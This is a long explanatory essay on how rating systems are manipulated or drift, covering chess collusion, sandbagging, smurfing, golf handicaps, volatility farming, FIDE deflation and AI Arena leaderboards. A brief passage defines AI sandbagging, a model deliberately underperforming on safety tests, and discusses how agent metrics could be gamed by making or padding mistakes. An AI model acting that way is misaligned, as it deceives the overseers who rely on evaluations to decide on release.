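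The board barred players from gaining rating points against opponents at their rating floors in matches and round robins. Six months later, the delegates lowered the floors by 100 points and lifted the ban. The change left fewer players stuck at their floors, which made the method harder to use but still possible.

The US Chess Ratings Committee went further in a general revision of the system from the same period. Its new method for provisional ratings worked better when opponents differed greatly in strength, and it used a player's age to estimate a first rating when two unrated players met. The committee also added bonus points for players who did much better than expected in an event, so that fast-improving juniors could catch up. People who arrange results could exploit these points, but the committee awarded them only in events of at least four rounds in which the player met no opponent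 more than once, which excluded long matches between two friends. First ratings are still a problem, and *Ratings Committee Report* (Glickman, 2026) lists corrections to the way the federation sets them.

### Alexandru Crișan

The Romanian player Alexandru Crișan had a FIDE rating of 2635 in 1998, although he had played no notable games against Romania's leading players and had never appeared at a Chess Olympiad. Investigators found that he had obtained his grandmaster title with faked tournament reports, a method that doesn't require opponents who are willing to lose.

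The Romanian federation at first favoured sanctions, but Crișan then took it over as president and restored his own rating, according to Chess.com's *The Grandmaster Who Faked His Title*. He also suspended two players and sued for defamation. FIDE told him to prove his strength in three tournaments that it would choose. The first was the July 2001 Vidmar Memorial in Portorož, Slovenia, which he entered as world number 46, according to ChessBase's *Al microscopio* (2001). He drew one game and lost eight.

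Crișan scored half a point from nine games, the expected result for a player about 490 points weaker than the rest of the field. Yet his rating fell by only 47 points, to 2588. With his K-factor of 10, that loss implies an expected score of about 5.2, since 10 × (0.5 − 5.2) = −47. A low K-factor limits how much one bad event can lower an established player's rating, which also slowed the correction of Crișan's false rating. Each further result like it would have taken off fewer points as his rating fell, and after ten more against similar fields he would still have been rated about 2340.

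A FIDE committee recommended in September 2001 that the federation revoke his rating and titles. At the end of 2010, FIDE's website still listed him as a grandmaster with 2588 points. FIDE removed the titles in 2015 and cut the rating to 2132, effective from October 2001.

### Regions and countries

Whole groups can also have wrong ratings without any fraud, as the juniors in Kazakhstan and Australia do. *Seven Degrees of Separation* (Bodek, 2019), a student research project, tested this on American school championships, where children who earned their ratings in their own region meet opponents from the rest of the country. It compared results with expected scores in 6,383 games between elementary-school players and 3,524 between older pupils, from 2004 to 2018. In both age groups, players from the region around Texas scored about ten percentage points less than expected from their ratings.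 In 113 games against children from the South Atlantic states, they were expected to score 0.53 points per game but scored 0.39, which means their ratings were about 100 points too high relative to those opponents.

For most other regions the error was only two or three percentage points. Bodek left out players rated above 2000, who travel more and so have better-connected ratings.

Myanmar in the 1990s was a more extreme case. Several of its players earned grandmaster-level FIDE ratings, largely in tournaments at home, but their results abroad fell well short of that level. Many people suspected arranged games. The ratings alone were not enough to confirm this, because a country's best players can also become overrated through honest games, by winning points from overrated newcomers to the national pool.

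### How far collusion can go

If a group of players gains no new rating points, its members can raise one player's rating only so far by fixing games. In *Becoming the World's Highest Rated Chess Player*, Shah (2022) asked how high one player's rating can climb if n people start with equal ratings and fix the results of k games among themselves.

With two people, the best plan is for one of them to win every game. Each win widens the rating gap between them, so the next win earns fewer points. Shah proved that the winner's gain grows only about as fast as half the logarithm of the number of games. On the chess scale, this means about 200 points for every tenfold increase in games. With a K-factor of 20, the winner gains 78 points from 10 games, 265 from 100, 471 from 1,000 and 672 from 10,000.

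More accomplices help, because no single loser sinks so far. If a player rated 1500 wins 100 games in a row against opponents who also start at 1500, the update formula gives these results:

| Opponents who share the 100 losses | Winner's final rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1765 |
| 10 | 1885 |
| 100 | 1905 |

The first nine extra people are worth 120 points and the next ninety only 20.

Shah found a better plan than having everyone lose to the same person. The players are arranged in a line, and each one beats the next whenever the rating gap between them is below a fixed limit. The best limit is about 385 points under the chess formula. Points pass up the line, and nobody has to win them from someone rated far below. The top rating then grows in proportion to the cube root of k, so playing eight times as many games doubles the gain.

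To raise the first player by R points, the group needs a line of players whose length is proportional to R. The average rating in the line and the number of players each point must pass through are also proportional to R. Multiplying the three gives a number of games proportional to R³, so the first player's gain grows as the cube root of the number of games.

The number of people needed also grows as the cube root of k. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 10 people for 1,000 games and 100 for a million. Extra people at the far end of the line add almost nothing. Shah showed that even an unlimited supply of accomplices can improve the growth rate by at most a factor of the cube root of log k, which is about 2.4 for a million games.

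Shah's limit assumes that points only move from one player to another. The isolated club with its stream of newcomers breaks this assumption, and A's rating there rose by 20 points every eleven games without slowing. Someone who wants a false rating gains far more from a formula that creates points than from having many friends.

### Win trading

In online games, win trading means that two players agree to take turns losing to each other. Under plain Elo, this barely changes their ratings, because the wins and losses almost exactly cancel out.

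Players can gain by trading wins when a win brings something that a loss does not take away. Some games give prizes for reaching a number of wins, and some have floors like those in American chess. *Hearthstone*, a digital card game, has ranks below which a player cannot fall during a season, so a player who has just reached one can lose games on purpose without dropping in rank. In other cases only one side benefits, and the loser is a spare account that nobody cares about or a friend who has finished playing for the season.

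The traders also have to be matched against each other. Online games normally choose opponents automatically from the people waiting to play, so an arranged pairing is unlikely when thousands are waiting. But near the top of the ranking, or in the middle of the night, there may be only a handful of suitable opponents. Two players who start searching at the same moment then have a good chance of facing each other, and they can cancel and try again if they don't.

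In team games, an arranged loss also changes the ratings of players who had no part in the arrangement. If one member of a five-player team deliberately makes the team lose, the other four lose rating points too, and the five winners gain points they did not earn.

### Account boosting

In account boosting, every game may be a real contest, but the rating ends up with the wrong person. In the simplest form, a stronger player logs in to a customer's account, wins games until it reaches the agreed rank, and then returns it. Boosters sell this service openly on websites, usually priced by the starting and finishing ranks.

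Suppose a customer with the skill of a 1500 player hires a booster with the skill of a 2000 player, and every opponent's rating matches the account's. With a K-factor of 20, the booster needs about 67 games on average to raise the account from 1500 to 1900. If the customer takes over at 2000, the rating also takes about 67 games to fall to 1600. A customer who wants the rank for display or for an end-of-season reward can avoid this fall by not playing, as chess players did before a qualifying list appeared.

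In the other common form of boosting, the customer keeps playing on the account and the booster joins the same team. The booster usually plays on a second account with a low rating, a practice called smurfing, so that the game does not find stronger opponents to balance the team. If a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths, a booster of strength 2000 and four players of strength 1500 make a team of strength 1600. Its expected score against a team of strength 1500 is 0.64, but the displayed ratings predict 0.5. The customer gains about 2.8 points per game at first. This is slower than handing over the password, but nobody else uses the customer's account, so a check of logins finds nothing wrong.

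It is hard to tell how common boosting and win trading are. Publishers sometimes announce how many accounts they have banned, but that number depends on how hard they looked and leaves out the cheaters they missed. A sudden run of wins is weak evidence of cheating by itself, because players who have improved or returned from a long break can have one too.

### What a false rating depends on

Someone who arranges results must control both sides of a game or the report of it. Bloodgood, according to his accusers, controlled the players, while Crișan controlled the paperwork. Win traders must also get paired with each other, so they depend on few other opponents being available. Account boosting needs no cooperation from opponents, only an organiser who cannot tell who is playing.

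To keep a false rating, a player must also avoid ordinary opponents. If Bloodgood played at a 1700 level, 50 games against accurately rated 1700 players, with a K-factor of 20, would have taken nearly 500 points off his 2712 rating. He played more than 50 games in an average month, but almost all of them were inside the prison.

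## Why do some players lower their rating on purpose?

Unlike Crișan and the customers of boosters, some players want a rating below their real strength, because it can bring easier opponents, a head start or entry to a competition with weaker rivals. Losing or underperforming on purpose to get such a rating is called sandbagging. It takes less organisation than arranging wins, because a player can lose without the opponent's help.

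### Prizes for weaker players

Large American chess tournaments split the field into sections by rating and offer cash prizes in each, so that club players have a chance to win something. A section for players rated under 1800 can pay its winner $4,000 or more. A player whose real strength is above 1800 has a good chance of winning that money if their rating drops below 1800.

Players can lower their ratings quickly. US Chess, the United States federation, sets the K-factor according to how reliable each rating is, and for an experienced player rated 1850 in a five-round event it is about 28. Five losses to opponents with the same rating would lower this player's rating by 70 points, to 1780, which is low enough to enter the under-1800 section the following week.

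Chess.com's help page *What is a Sandbagger?* describes the usual signs of sandbagging. A sandbagger often resigns several games in a row after a few moves, sometimes giving away the queen first so that the loss looks like a blunder. The losses may come just before a tournament or club match. Some players on the site lose on purpose even when there is no prize to win, because a lower rating gets them weaker opponents in automatic pairings.

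US Chess uses rating floors to limit how far a player's rating can fall. A player's floor is their highest established rating minus 200, rounded down to the nearest hundred (Glickman and Doan, 2025, *The US Chess Rating system*). For example, a player who once reached 1941 has a floor of 1700. These floors run from 1200 to 2100, so a player who has never reached 1400 has only the general minimum, which is at most 150.

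A floor reduces the profit from sandbagging but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the player with the 1700 floor still plays at a 1941 level and enters an under-1800 section. Against opponents rated 1750, the expected score is 0.75 per game, or 5.25 points over seven rounds. Without the floor, this player could drop into an under-1600 section, where the expected score against opponents rated 1550 would be 0.90 per game, or 6.3 points.

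A second kind of floor applies after a big win. A player who wins at least $4,000 in an under-1800 section gets a floor of 1800 and can't enter that section again. By then the player has already received the prize, and US Chess may not hear about it. A contributor to the US Chess forum wrote in *Money Floors* that the federation could track these prizes only through players' own reports. The contributor also said that the tournament organiser CCA keeps its own floors because the same people kept winning the same sections.

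Floors are hardest on players whose play has really declined. Someone who peaked at 2000 and now plays at a 1600 level has a floor of 1800, so they can't enter the under-1800 section and should expect to score about 24% against opponents rated 1800. *How does one petition to have their rating floor lowered?* explains that they can ask the federation in writing for a lower floor, but they have to give a reason.

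Some ageing players may like having a rating floor because it spares them from seeing their rating collapse. Contributors to the forum thread *1200 and 1300 peak rating floors now in effect* discussed whether floors keep people from quitting, and one saw little evidence that floors below about 1600 did. In his 2026 report, Glickman noted that ratings still cluster at levels that look like floors. This would be expected if many players' skill had fallen below their floors, but we can't tell those players from sandbaggers by the clustering alone.

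### Golf handicaps

In golf, a handicap is the number of strokes a player may subtract from their score. Weaker players have higher handicaps, so that players of different ability can compete for one prize. A golfer who seems worse than they are gets extra strokes in every handicap competition, without having to enter a lower section.

The R&A, one of golf's two governing bodies, sets out the worldwide rules for calculating handicaps in *Handicap Index Calculation*. A player's Handicap Index is the average of the best 8 of their last 20 scores, after adjustments for the course and the day's conditions. The other 12 scores don't count, so an occasional deliberately bad round achieves little. A sandbagger has to post bad scores most of the time or avoid posting good ones.

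Two caps slow any rise. Both start from the player's lowest index of the past 365 days. The soft cap halves whatever part of a rise exceeds 3 strokes, and the hard cap stops the index at 5 strokes above the low point. In the example that England Golf's *What is a "Soft Cap"* gives, a player with a low index of 14.8 now averages 19.71, a rise of 4.91. The first 3 strokes count in full and the other 1.91 count half, so the new index is 18.8. The same player's index would respond to other averages like this:

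| Average of the best 8 scores | Rise above the low index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 | 2.0 | 16.8 |
| 19.71 | 4.91 | 18.8 |
| 21.8 | 7.0 | 19.8 |
| 24.8 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Because the low point covers only a year, a patient cheat can raise the index again later.

A separate rule deals with unusually good scores. If a player's adjusted score is at least 7 strokes better than their index, the system takes 1 stroke off each of their last 20 scores, or 2 strokes if the score is at least 10 better. This immediately lowers the index by the same amount, on top of the normal effect of a good round. Suppose a player with an index of 15.0 posts a 2.0, which replaces a 17.0 among their best eight scores. The average falls by 15/8, or 1.9 strokes, and the exceptional-score rule takes off another 2, leaving an index of 11.1. The USGA, golf's American governing body, explains that the reduction doesn't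 apply to later scores, so it fades as they replace the old ones.

The rule lowers a player's handicap only after the round, when everyone else has already lost the competition. National Club Golfer's *How does the Exceptional Score Reduction work?* describes a competition, held a few weeks after the new system arrived, that someone won with a score 13 strokes better than their handicap. There is no evidence that the winner sandbagged, and a fast-improving beginner can produce the same score.

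The caps hurt honest golfers most when their game gets much worse in a short time. In the last row of the table, a player who has really become 10 strokes worse receives only 5 extra strokes. A club's handicap committee can override the cap, but the USGA's *Understanding the soft cap and hard cap under the World Handicap System* (2024) says this is reserved for special circumstances such as injury or illness. It adds that most capped players return to their normal level and that the soft cap often makes a difference of only a few tenths of a stroke. The caps therefore do little harm in an ordinary slump. They affect an older golfer in steady decline more often, although the yearly window lets the index catch up eventually.

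### Smurfing and new accounts

Online, a strong player who wants weak opponents can open a new account, which starts with a modest rating, instead of losing games on purpose. This is the other main use of smurfing, besides helping a friend's account to climb.

In September 2023 Valve, the publisher of the team game *Dota 2*, permanently banned 90,000 smurf accounts that had been active over the previous few months. Its announcement, reproduced in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve bans thousands of Dota 2 smurfing accounts, threatens greater future punishments*, defined smurf accounts as alternate accounts that players use to avoid games at their correct matchmaking rating, or to cheat, abandon games or abuse others without consequences. The 90,000 therefore include accounts used for purposes other than easy wins, and one person may have owned several of them.

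A smurf's advantage lasts until their rating catches up with their skill, so the obvious remedy is to make new ratings move fast. With a K-factor of 80 instead of 20, the booster who needed about 67 games to take an account from 1500 to 1900 would need about 17. Lichess, a free chess site, starts newcomers with a 95% confidence interval of 500 to 2500, so early results change their ratings a lot.

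US Chess goes further for players without a rating. An adult over 26 with no rating from any other system starts at 1300. If the player wins all five games of a first tournament against opponents rated 1500, the formula gives a new rating of about 1900, the level at which a perfect score would be expected. US Chess then rates everyone in the event a second time using the new estimates, so the losers lose points as if they had faced a 1900 player. Established players can also climb quickly because of bonus points, which the ratings committee added in the 1990s. Under the current formula, if a player's ordinary gain over an event of m games, K × (S − E), is larger than 10√m, the player receives the excess again. A player rated 1500 who wins five games against equals gains about 93 points from the ordinary formula and 70 more from the bonus.

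The bonus only adds points, so a declining player who has one lucky weekend also gets it and must then lose the extra points at the ordinary rate. The ratings of people who return after a long break also adjust slowly, because they rest on many earlier games. Glickman's committee is considering a rule that would treat such a rating as resting on fewer games. In a four-game event, cutting the effective number of games from 20 to 6 would raise the K-factor from 33 to 80. This would help honest returning players reach an accurate rating sooner, but it would also let anyone who came back intending to lose lower their rating faster.

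Fast correction doesn't stop a smurf who deliberately loses enough games to stay low, or who opens another account. *Dota 2* is free to play, so a new account costs nothing. Valve therefore also traced the banned accounts to their owners' main accounts. PC Gamer's *Valve banned 90,000 smurf accounts from Dota 2* reports that, from then on, a main account linked to a smurf could receive anything from a temporary cut in its behaviour score to a permanent ban. The threat works because players don't want to lose years of progress on their main accounts.

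### Losing now to gain more later

Sandbaggers and smurfs want a low rating. In volatility farming, a player loses on purpose in order to end up with a higher one.

The method exploits rating systems that adjust more for players with erratic results. Glicko-2, the successor to Glicko, estimates each player's volatility from how much their results vary, and higher volatility makes later rating changes larger. TopCoder, a site for programming contests, uses a similar number in the same way. This is sensible because wildly varying results suggest that the current rating is inaccurate, but players can produce such results by losing on purpose.

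Bodwin and Zhang (2022) describe the steps in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*. The player first loses many games, until the system offers only opponents so weak that the player can win or lose at will. Then the player alternates wins and losses, which keeps the rating roughly level while the volatility climbs. Finally, the player tries to win every game, and each win adds far more than it would have at the start. For example, if the effective K-factor has risen from 20 to 60, a win over an equal opponent adds 30 points instead of 10.

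Players used this method in the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, whose competitive league ranked them with a version of Glicko-2. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) reports that people had discovered the same weakness in TopCoder's system.

Ebtekar, who blogs as EbTech, and Liu estimated how much a top player could gain by losing on purpose. They took the contest history of "tourist", one of the world's best competitive programmers, from another site, Codeforces, and ran it through TopCoder's formula. With honest results throughout, tourist's rating came to 3284. In the manipulated version, he plays normally for 45 rounds, then spends the next 45 finishing last on purpose whenever his rating is above 2975. After 15 more normal rounds, his rating reaches 3807, which is 523 points higher than with honest play.

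This was a simulation, and tourist never did it. The trick would also suit him unusually well, because he finishes near the top of almost every contest and high volatility would multiply his many large gains. A commenter on the post doubted that it would work as well on Lichess, since a player who rises 100 points above their usual level meets opponents who beat them. High volatility makes those losses larger too. But the player can keep the gain by stopping at the peak, as the owner of a boosted account can.

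Some organisations deter this sort of calculation by keeping parts of the formula secret. Bodwin and Zhang give the rating system URS as an example, but they point out that players who can't predict their rating changes are less likely to notice a wrongly recorded result or a software bug.

### A formula that never rewards a worse result

Ebtekar and Liu designed a public formula, Elo-MMR, that removes the incentive. It is for contests in which many people compete at once and finish in order. After each contest, it estimates the level at which each player performed, by weighing the rivals they beat against those who beat them. A player's rating is then a kind of average of these performances. In slightly simplified form, it is the value of s that solves

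w₀ × (s − p₀) + the sum, over past contests k, of w_k × tanh((s − p_k) / c) = 0

Here p_k is the performance in contest k, w_k is a positive weight that shrinks as the player enters later contests, and c is a positive constant. The first term holds the player's starting rating and a summary of their older ratings. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so a performance far from the rest has only a limited effect.

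The paper's theorem on incentives says that a better result in any past contest can never leave the player with a lower rating today. The proof has three steps:

- Beating one more rival raises the player's estimated performance in that contest.
- A higher p_k makes the left side of the equation negative at the old rating, and only a larger s brings it back to zero. The rating therefore rises.
- A higher rating after one contest also raises the estimate of the player's performance in the next, so the advantage carries forward.

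The second step works because the weights don't depend on the player's results. In Glicko-2, the weights depend on results through the volatility, so a bad result can make later good results raise the rating more.

Elo-MMR still adjusts the ratings of inconsistent players faster. Their past performances lie far from their current rating, on the flat parts of the curve, so they do little to limit how much a new result changes the rating. The designers therefore kept the benefit of volatility without storing a number that players could manipulate.

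Plain Elo with a fixed K-factor has the same protection. Ten extra points from an earlier win slightly raise the player's expected score in the next game, but with a K-factor of 20, the player gains at most 0.3 points less for winning that game or loses at most 0.3 points more for losing it.

The theorem takes as given which contests everyone entered and how the other players did, so it doesn't cover someone who protects a rating by not playing. It also doesn't prevent ordinary sandbagging. If worse results never raise a rating, a player who wants a lower one can reliably get it by losing, and only the prize rules can make that unprofitable.

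### AI scores that gave credit for mistakes

In AI research, "sandbagging" instead means that a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities, such as one used to decide whether the model is safe to release.

On Arena's vote-based leaderboards, a provider has little reason to make its own model lose. There is no prize for the best model below 1400 points, and a low score doesn't bring a model easier opponents the way it does for a smurf. The Bradley–Terry fit has no volatility term to exploit, and an extra lost vote always lowers the loser's score. A poor result in private testing may stay hidden, but the provider gains nothing from it. People who vote dishonestly against a rival are making someone else's model lose.

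In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Its users work with one randomly assigned model instead of comparing two. Arena measures several signals from each session, such as whether the user marks the task as a success, and estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average one. The first version averaged five signals, and two of them, Steerability and Bash Recovery, measured only what happened after something had gone wrong.

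Steerability measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. In an invented example of 100 turns per model, model A needs 5 corrections and fixes 4 of the mistakes, scoring 80%. Model B needs 40 corrections and fixes 36, scoring 90%. B ranks higher even though it made eight times as many mistakes and left four unfixed, compared with one for A. A's care may even lower its score, because the few mistakes it still makes are probably the hard ones. If A had made another 20 mistakes, all trivial, and fixed them, it would have scored 96%.

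On 30 September 2026, Arena acknowledged that its old score gave models more chances to pass when they made more mistakes, and no credit for getting things right the first time. It didn't show that the newest models needed fewer corrections than others. The new version evaluates every turn that Arena can judge, so a correct first answer counts, and repeated corrections weigh more heavily than one that the model resolves at once.

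Bash Recovery had the same flaw. When a command failed in Bash, a program through which an agent runs typed commands on a computer, the score counted how many attempts the model needed before one succeeded. A model that never failed got no credit. Any later command that worked, even one unrelated to the failure, could also count as a recovery, so a model could have stopped the count by listing the files in a folder.

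Arena replaced this score on 12 October with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command, so a session without failures now helps a model. Arena also replaced its rules for detecting failures, which had flagged some correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed real errors inside chains of commands. A language model now judges what each command was for, what went wrong and whether the agent caused it. Arena reported that many models' scores shifted.

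Nothing suggests that a provider had trained a model to make mistakes to raise these two scores. Doing so would probably have lowered the model's scores on the other signals, such as users' praise and complaints. But by 18 November the index averaged only four signals, according to Arena, so these two now carry more weight and together make up half of it. There is also a smaller way to manipulate the failures-per-command score. An agent with 5 failures in 100 commands could halve its failure rate by running 100 more that are too simple to fail, unless Arena finds a way to discount them.

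## Do ratings keep their meaning from year to year?

A rating can become misleading even when nobody manipulates it. Inflation means that the rating for a given level of skill rises over the years, and deflation means it falls. Two players rated 1800 in different decades may therefore differ a lot in strength. This drift depends on who joins a rating pool, who leaves it and who plays whom.

### How points drain out of a pool

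Suppose a child enters the pool with a rating of 1200, improves, and quits chess at 1800. If everyone has the same K-factor, the child gained those 600 points from opponents and took them out of the pool by quitting. If 100 players remain, their average rating has fallen by 6 points, although none of them plays worse. A player who loses points and then quits has the opposite effect. Whether a pool inflates or deflates therefore depends on how its federation sets first ratings and how much people improve before they quit.

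FIDE gives juniors a K-factor of 40, twice that of most adults, which reduces the deflation caused by underrated juniors but doesn't stop it. A 2019 ChessBase article gives the example of a junior and an adult who are both rated 1600, though the junior plays at a 1700 level. The adult's true expected score is 0.36, but the rating formula uses 0.5. On average the adult loses 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 points per game and the junior gains 5.6. By the time the junior has gained the missing 100 points, the junior's adult opponents have lost about 50 in total. Those adults are now underrated and take points from their next opponents.

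Games between two juniors add no points to their combined total, so juniors who mostly play one another can improve without their ratings rising, as happened in Kazakhstan and Australia. ChessBase expected a similar lag in India, where the number of juniors was growing fast and few of them played foreigners. Their ratings would lag even if no one had deliberately isolated them.

Some federations add points to make up for this. Chess Scotland raises a junior's rating before it calculates the opponent's expected score, so when two equally rated juniors draw, both gain points. If a player's performance in a tournament is at least 300 points above their rating, the German federation uses that performance instead of the rating to rate their opponents.

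### FIDE's ratings spread apart

FIDE's first rating list, in 1971, had a minimum rating of 2200. By the end of 2012 FIDE had lowered the minimum to 1000, which brought in many children and beginners. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) attributes most of the deflation that followed to the formula for first ratings.

From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, so their first ratings were too low. Newcomers who started at 2000 or above lost points, so their first ratings were too high. The two errors roughly cancelled out. But from 2015 onwards, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and far more newcomers took points from the pool than added them.

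The drain began at the bottom of the list and took years to reach the top, which widened the gaps between high and low ratings. In the five years of games that Sonas examined, players with a 200-point advantage scored 68% instead of the expected 76%. Players rated about 1000 scored 19% against players rated about 1400, instead of the 8% expected from FIDE's table. Between 1000 and 2000, differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the ratings implied.

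The problem had been growing. In 2010 and 2011, players rated between 2400 and 2799 scored more than 95% against opponents rated at least 412 points below them. That figure fell to 94.2% in 2016 and 2017 and to 92.1% in 2022 and 2023. Sonas also noticed that every January list since 2010 contained between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, even though the list had grown much longer and inactive players stay on it. More of the newcomers had probably reached master strength than their ratings showed.

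Age is a simpler explanation for part of this. Juniors tend to have low ratings and improve, while older players tend to have high ratings and decline, so the favourite in a game between them will often score less than the ratings predict. Sonas (2023), in an earlier report also titled *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, addressed this objection after comments from the grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja. He identified players aged 20 to 38 as a stable group, because their actual score from 2015 to 2021 matched their expected score of 55.2%, but he still argued that ratings were too far apart at every age. He estimated that the whole list was missing about 110 million rating points.

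### The 2024 correction

On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by

0.4 × (2000 − rating)

About 350,000 players gained points, or some 85% of the list, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300 000 Players*. Nearly 70,000 players at or above 2000 kept their ratings. The formula keeps everyone in the same order but shrinks each gap below 2000 by 40%:

| Old rating | Points added | New rating |
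|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 400 | 1400 |
| 1450 | 220 | 1670 |
| 1950 | 20 | 1970 |
| 2100 | 0 | 2100 |

Before the correction, a player rated 1950 was 500 points above one rated 1450, and FIDE's table, which caps the gap at 400 points, gave the stronger player an expected score of 92%. The correction narrows the gap to 300 points and lowers the expected score to 85%. Sonas had found that the stronger player actually scored 86.6% in such games, so with a K-factor of 20 that player would now gain about 3 points over ten games instead of losing 11.

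FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and changed the formula for first ratings, which now counts two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. For example, a newcomer who scores one point from five games against opponents rated 1500 would have started at about 1260 under the old formula. The two draws change the score to two points from seven games against opponents averaging 1586, which gives a first rating of about 1430.

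The correction added about 70 million points, or 64% of what Sonas thought was missing. Some people at FIDE had wanted a correction half as large. When Sonas applied the full correction to the January 2022 ratings and replayed the next two years' results, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores. He described it as a one-time repair, mainly for players who had lost points to improving juniors over many years, and warned that games between juniors would still add no points.

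vladchess, in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, argues that deflation has continued. From March 2024 to June 2025 the average rating fell by about 1 point a month, while about 3,500 players a month joined the list. These figures are weak evidence, because newcomers lower an average simply by being beginners. In a list of 420,000 players, 3,500 newcomers whose ratings are 120 points below the average would pull it down by 1 point without changing anyone else's rating.

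The evidence that ratings in different countries have drifted apart is better, though not conclusive. vladchess compared FIDE ratings with those of URS, a rival system, and found that the gap between them varied widely by country. At a 2024 open in Sitges, Spain, about 20 Indian players rated below 2000 took part, and only one finished below his starting rank. They may not be typical, however, since families who pay for a trip to Spain may be the ones whose children are improving fastest. The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon thinks poorer federations have deflated ratings because registering tournaments with FIDE is expensive, while vladchess thinks the number of active young players matters more. Nobody intended this drift, but according to vladchess it has led some established European players to avoid events where they might meet underrated juniors.

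### Chess engines as an outside yardstick

Results alone can't show whether ratings across a whole pool have inflated, because if every player improved by the same amount, their results against one another would stay the same. Ratings among the top 1,000 chess players rose until about 2012, which could mean either that ratings had inflated or that the players had improved. More countries were producing strong grandmasters, including China, which had nobody in the top 100 in 1990.

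Researchers can test for rating inflation with chess engines, programs that play much better than any human and can evaluate individual moves. To do this, they run an engine on thousands of positions from old games and record how often the players chose the engine's recommended moves. If ratings had inflated by 100 points between two periods, players rated 2700 in the later period should play about as well as players rated 2600 in the earlier one.

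Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth made such a comparison in 2011. According to the research review in Bodek's project, they and two other groups found that Elo ratings do not inflate over time. Regan and other colleagues later used the same approach to compare countries and found that Canadian professionals played better than their international ratings predicted.

The engine studies examined top-level games up to about 2011, whereas Sonas found the worst distortion at lower ratings and in later years, so their findings don't contradict his. In its discussion of his tables, *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023) notes that from 2008 to 2012, every matchup in which favourites fell short of their expected score by more than 3 percentage points involved at least one player rated below 2000.

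Comparing players' moves with an engine's is also an imperfect way to measure skill in the newest games, because players now study with engines and memorise their recommendations. Agreement with an engine in the opening may reflect this preparation more than skill. Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out the opening moves.

### Why an Arena score has no fixed zero

Some causes of rating drift in chess are absent from Arena's vote-based tables. A finished AI model doesn't improve as a junior player does. It also doesn't take points away when it leaves the table, because Arena keeps its old votes in the calculation. Arena explained in August 2025 that battles against models no longer in the table still help to measure the ones that remain.

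Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because the fit determines only the differences between them. A leaderboard's operator must therefore choose a reference point, and some choices make scores change when models are added or removed.

Suppose a leaderboard sets the average score of its models at 1000, and its three models score 1100, 1000 and 900. A new model arrives that is 200 points better than the best of them. To keep the average at 1000, the new model gets 1225 and the others fall to 1025, 925 and 825. If the leaderboard then removes the weakest model and resets the average to 1000, the former leader falls again, to 967. It has lost 133 points although its answers and votes have not changed, and it is still 100 points ahead of the old runner-up. If the leaderboard had instead fixed the old runner-up at 1000, none of the old scores would have moved.

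A score of 1500 therefore doesn't stand for a fixed level of quality. The safest way to follow progress is to compare each new model with an old one that is still being compared in votes.

### Retired models and weak links

Many old models no longer appear in Arena's battles. Arena's policy allows it to retire a model that the public can no longer use, that has a newer version, or that cheaper models from several providers outperform. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) checked 243 public models in March and April 2025 and found that Arena had silently retired 205 of them by cutting their chance of appearing in a battle to almost zero. Arena's official list of retired models had only 47 names. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

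Arena had stopped using 80% of the proprietary models, 87.8% of the open-weight models (whose files anyone can download), and 89% of the fully open-source models.

Retirement matters because two models that have never met can be compared only through common opponents. The fit has a unique answer only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If no battle connects the old models with the new ones, the new models' ratings could all shift together by any amount without changing how well the fit matches the votes.

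When few votes connect two groups of models, comparisons between the groups are imprecise. Suppose the only link is 100 votes between one old model and one new model, split evenly. The 95% margin of error on the rating gap between these two is about 68 points either way, and every comparison across the groups includes this uncertainty. With 10,000 votes, the margin would be about 7 points.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by simulating 2,000 battles, twice, between seven imaginary models whose true scores ranged from 1000 to 1450. The fitted ratings put all seven in the right order when every model could meet every other, but misplaced the bottom four when restricted pairings split the network into unconnected groups. This shows what could go wrong, but not that Arena's own network had split. Arena has millions of votes, and each new model meets some that were there before it, so a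 chain of battles normally connects it to the older models.

Their other simulation changed what users ask over time. It had four models and two kinds of task, and model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D dropped out halfway, the four models ended up in a different order than when all of them stayed. D ranked too low because it had left before the tasks that suited it became common.

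In a simplified version, if B and D play equal numbers of battles on both kinds of task, B wins 55% overall, a lead of 35 points. If D leaves before the second kind appears, B's record stays at 90%, a lead of 382 points. Real models probably don't differ this much from task to task, so the distortion on Arena should be much smaller. Arena has given less weight to frequent pairings since July 2025, but reweighting old votes can't supply a retired model's answers to new kinds of question.

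In its reply to the paper, Arena disputed several other claims but promised to mark retired models clearly. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company has since 15 June 2025 kept a public list of models retired from battles, so readers can see which scores rest only on old votes.

### Anchored scores for agents

Arena's leaderboard for agents used to measure each model against the average one, so a model's score could fall just because better rivals had arrived. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Arena's announcements, records that on 18 November 2026 Arena changed to anchoring the scores to a set of established models that it keeps the same from release to release. A switch on the page shows the raw scores.

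In an invented example, a model completes 70% of its tasks while the average model completes 60%, giving it a score of +10. A month later, new models raise the average to 65%, and the model's score drops to +5 even though it still completes 70%. If Arena instead compares the model with a fixed group that completes 55%, its score is +15 in both months.

Anchoring has an advantage over a fixed zero if Arena keeps running the anchor models on new tasks. When users bring harder tasks, the anchors will also do worse, so the comparison stays roughly fair. If Arena retires the anchors and keeps their old results, harder tasks will make new models look worse than they are.

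Anchors also can't keep an index's meaning constant when its components change. In the same update, Arena dropped a signal called Tool Hallucination, which measured how often an agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist, because leading models now rarely do this. The decision was sensible, but index scores from before and after it measure slightly different things.

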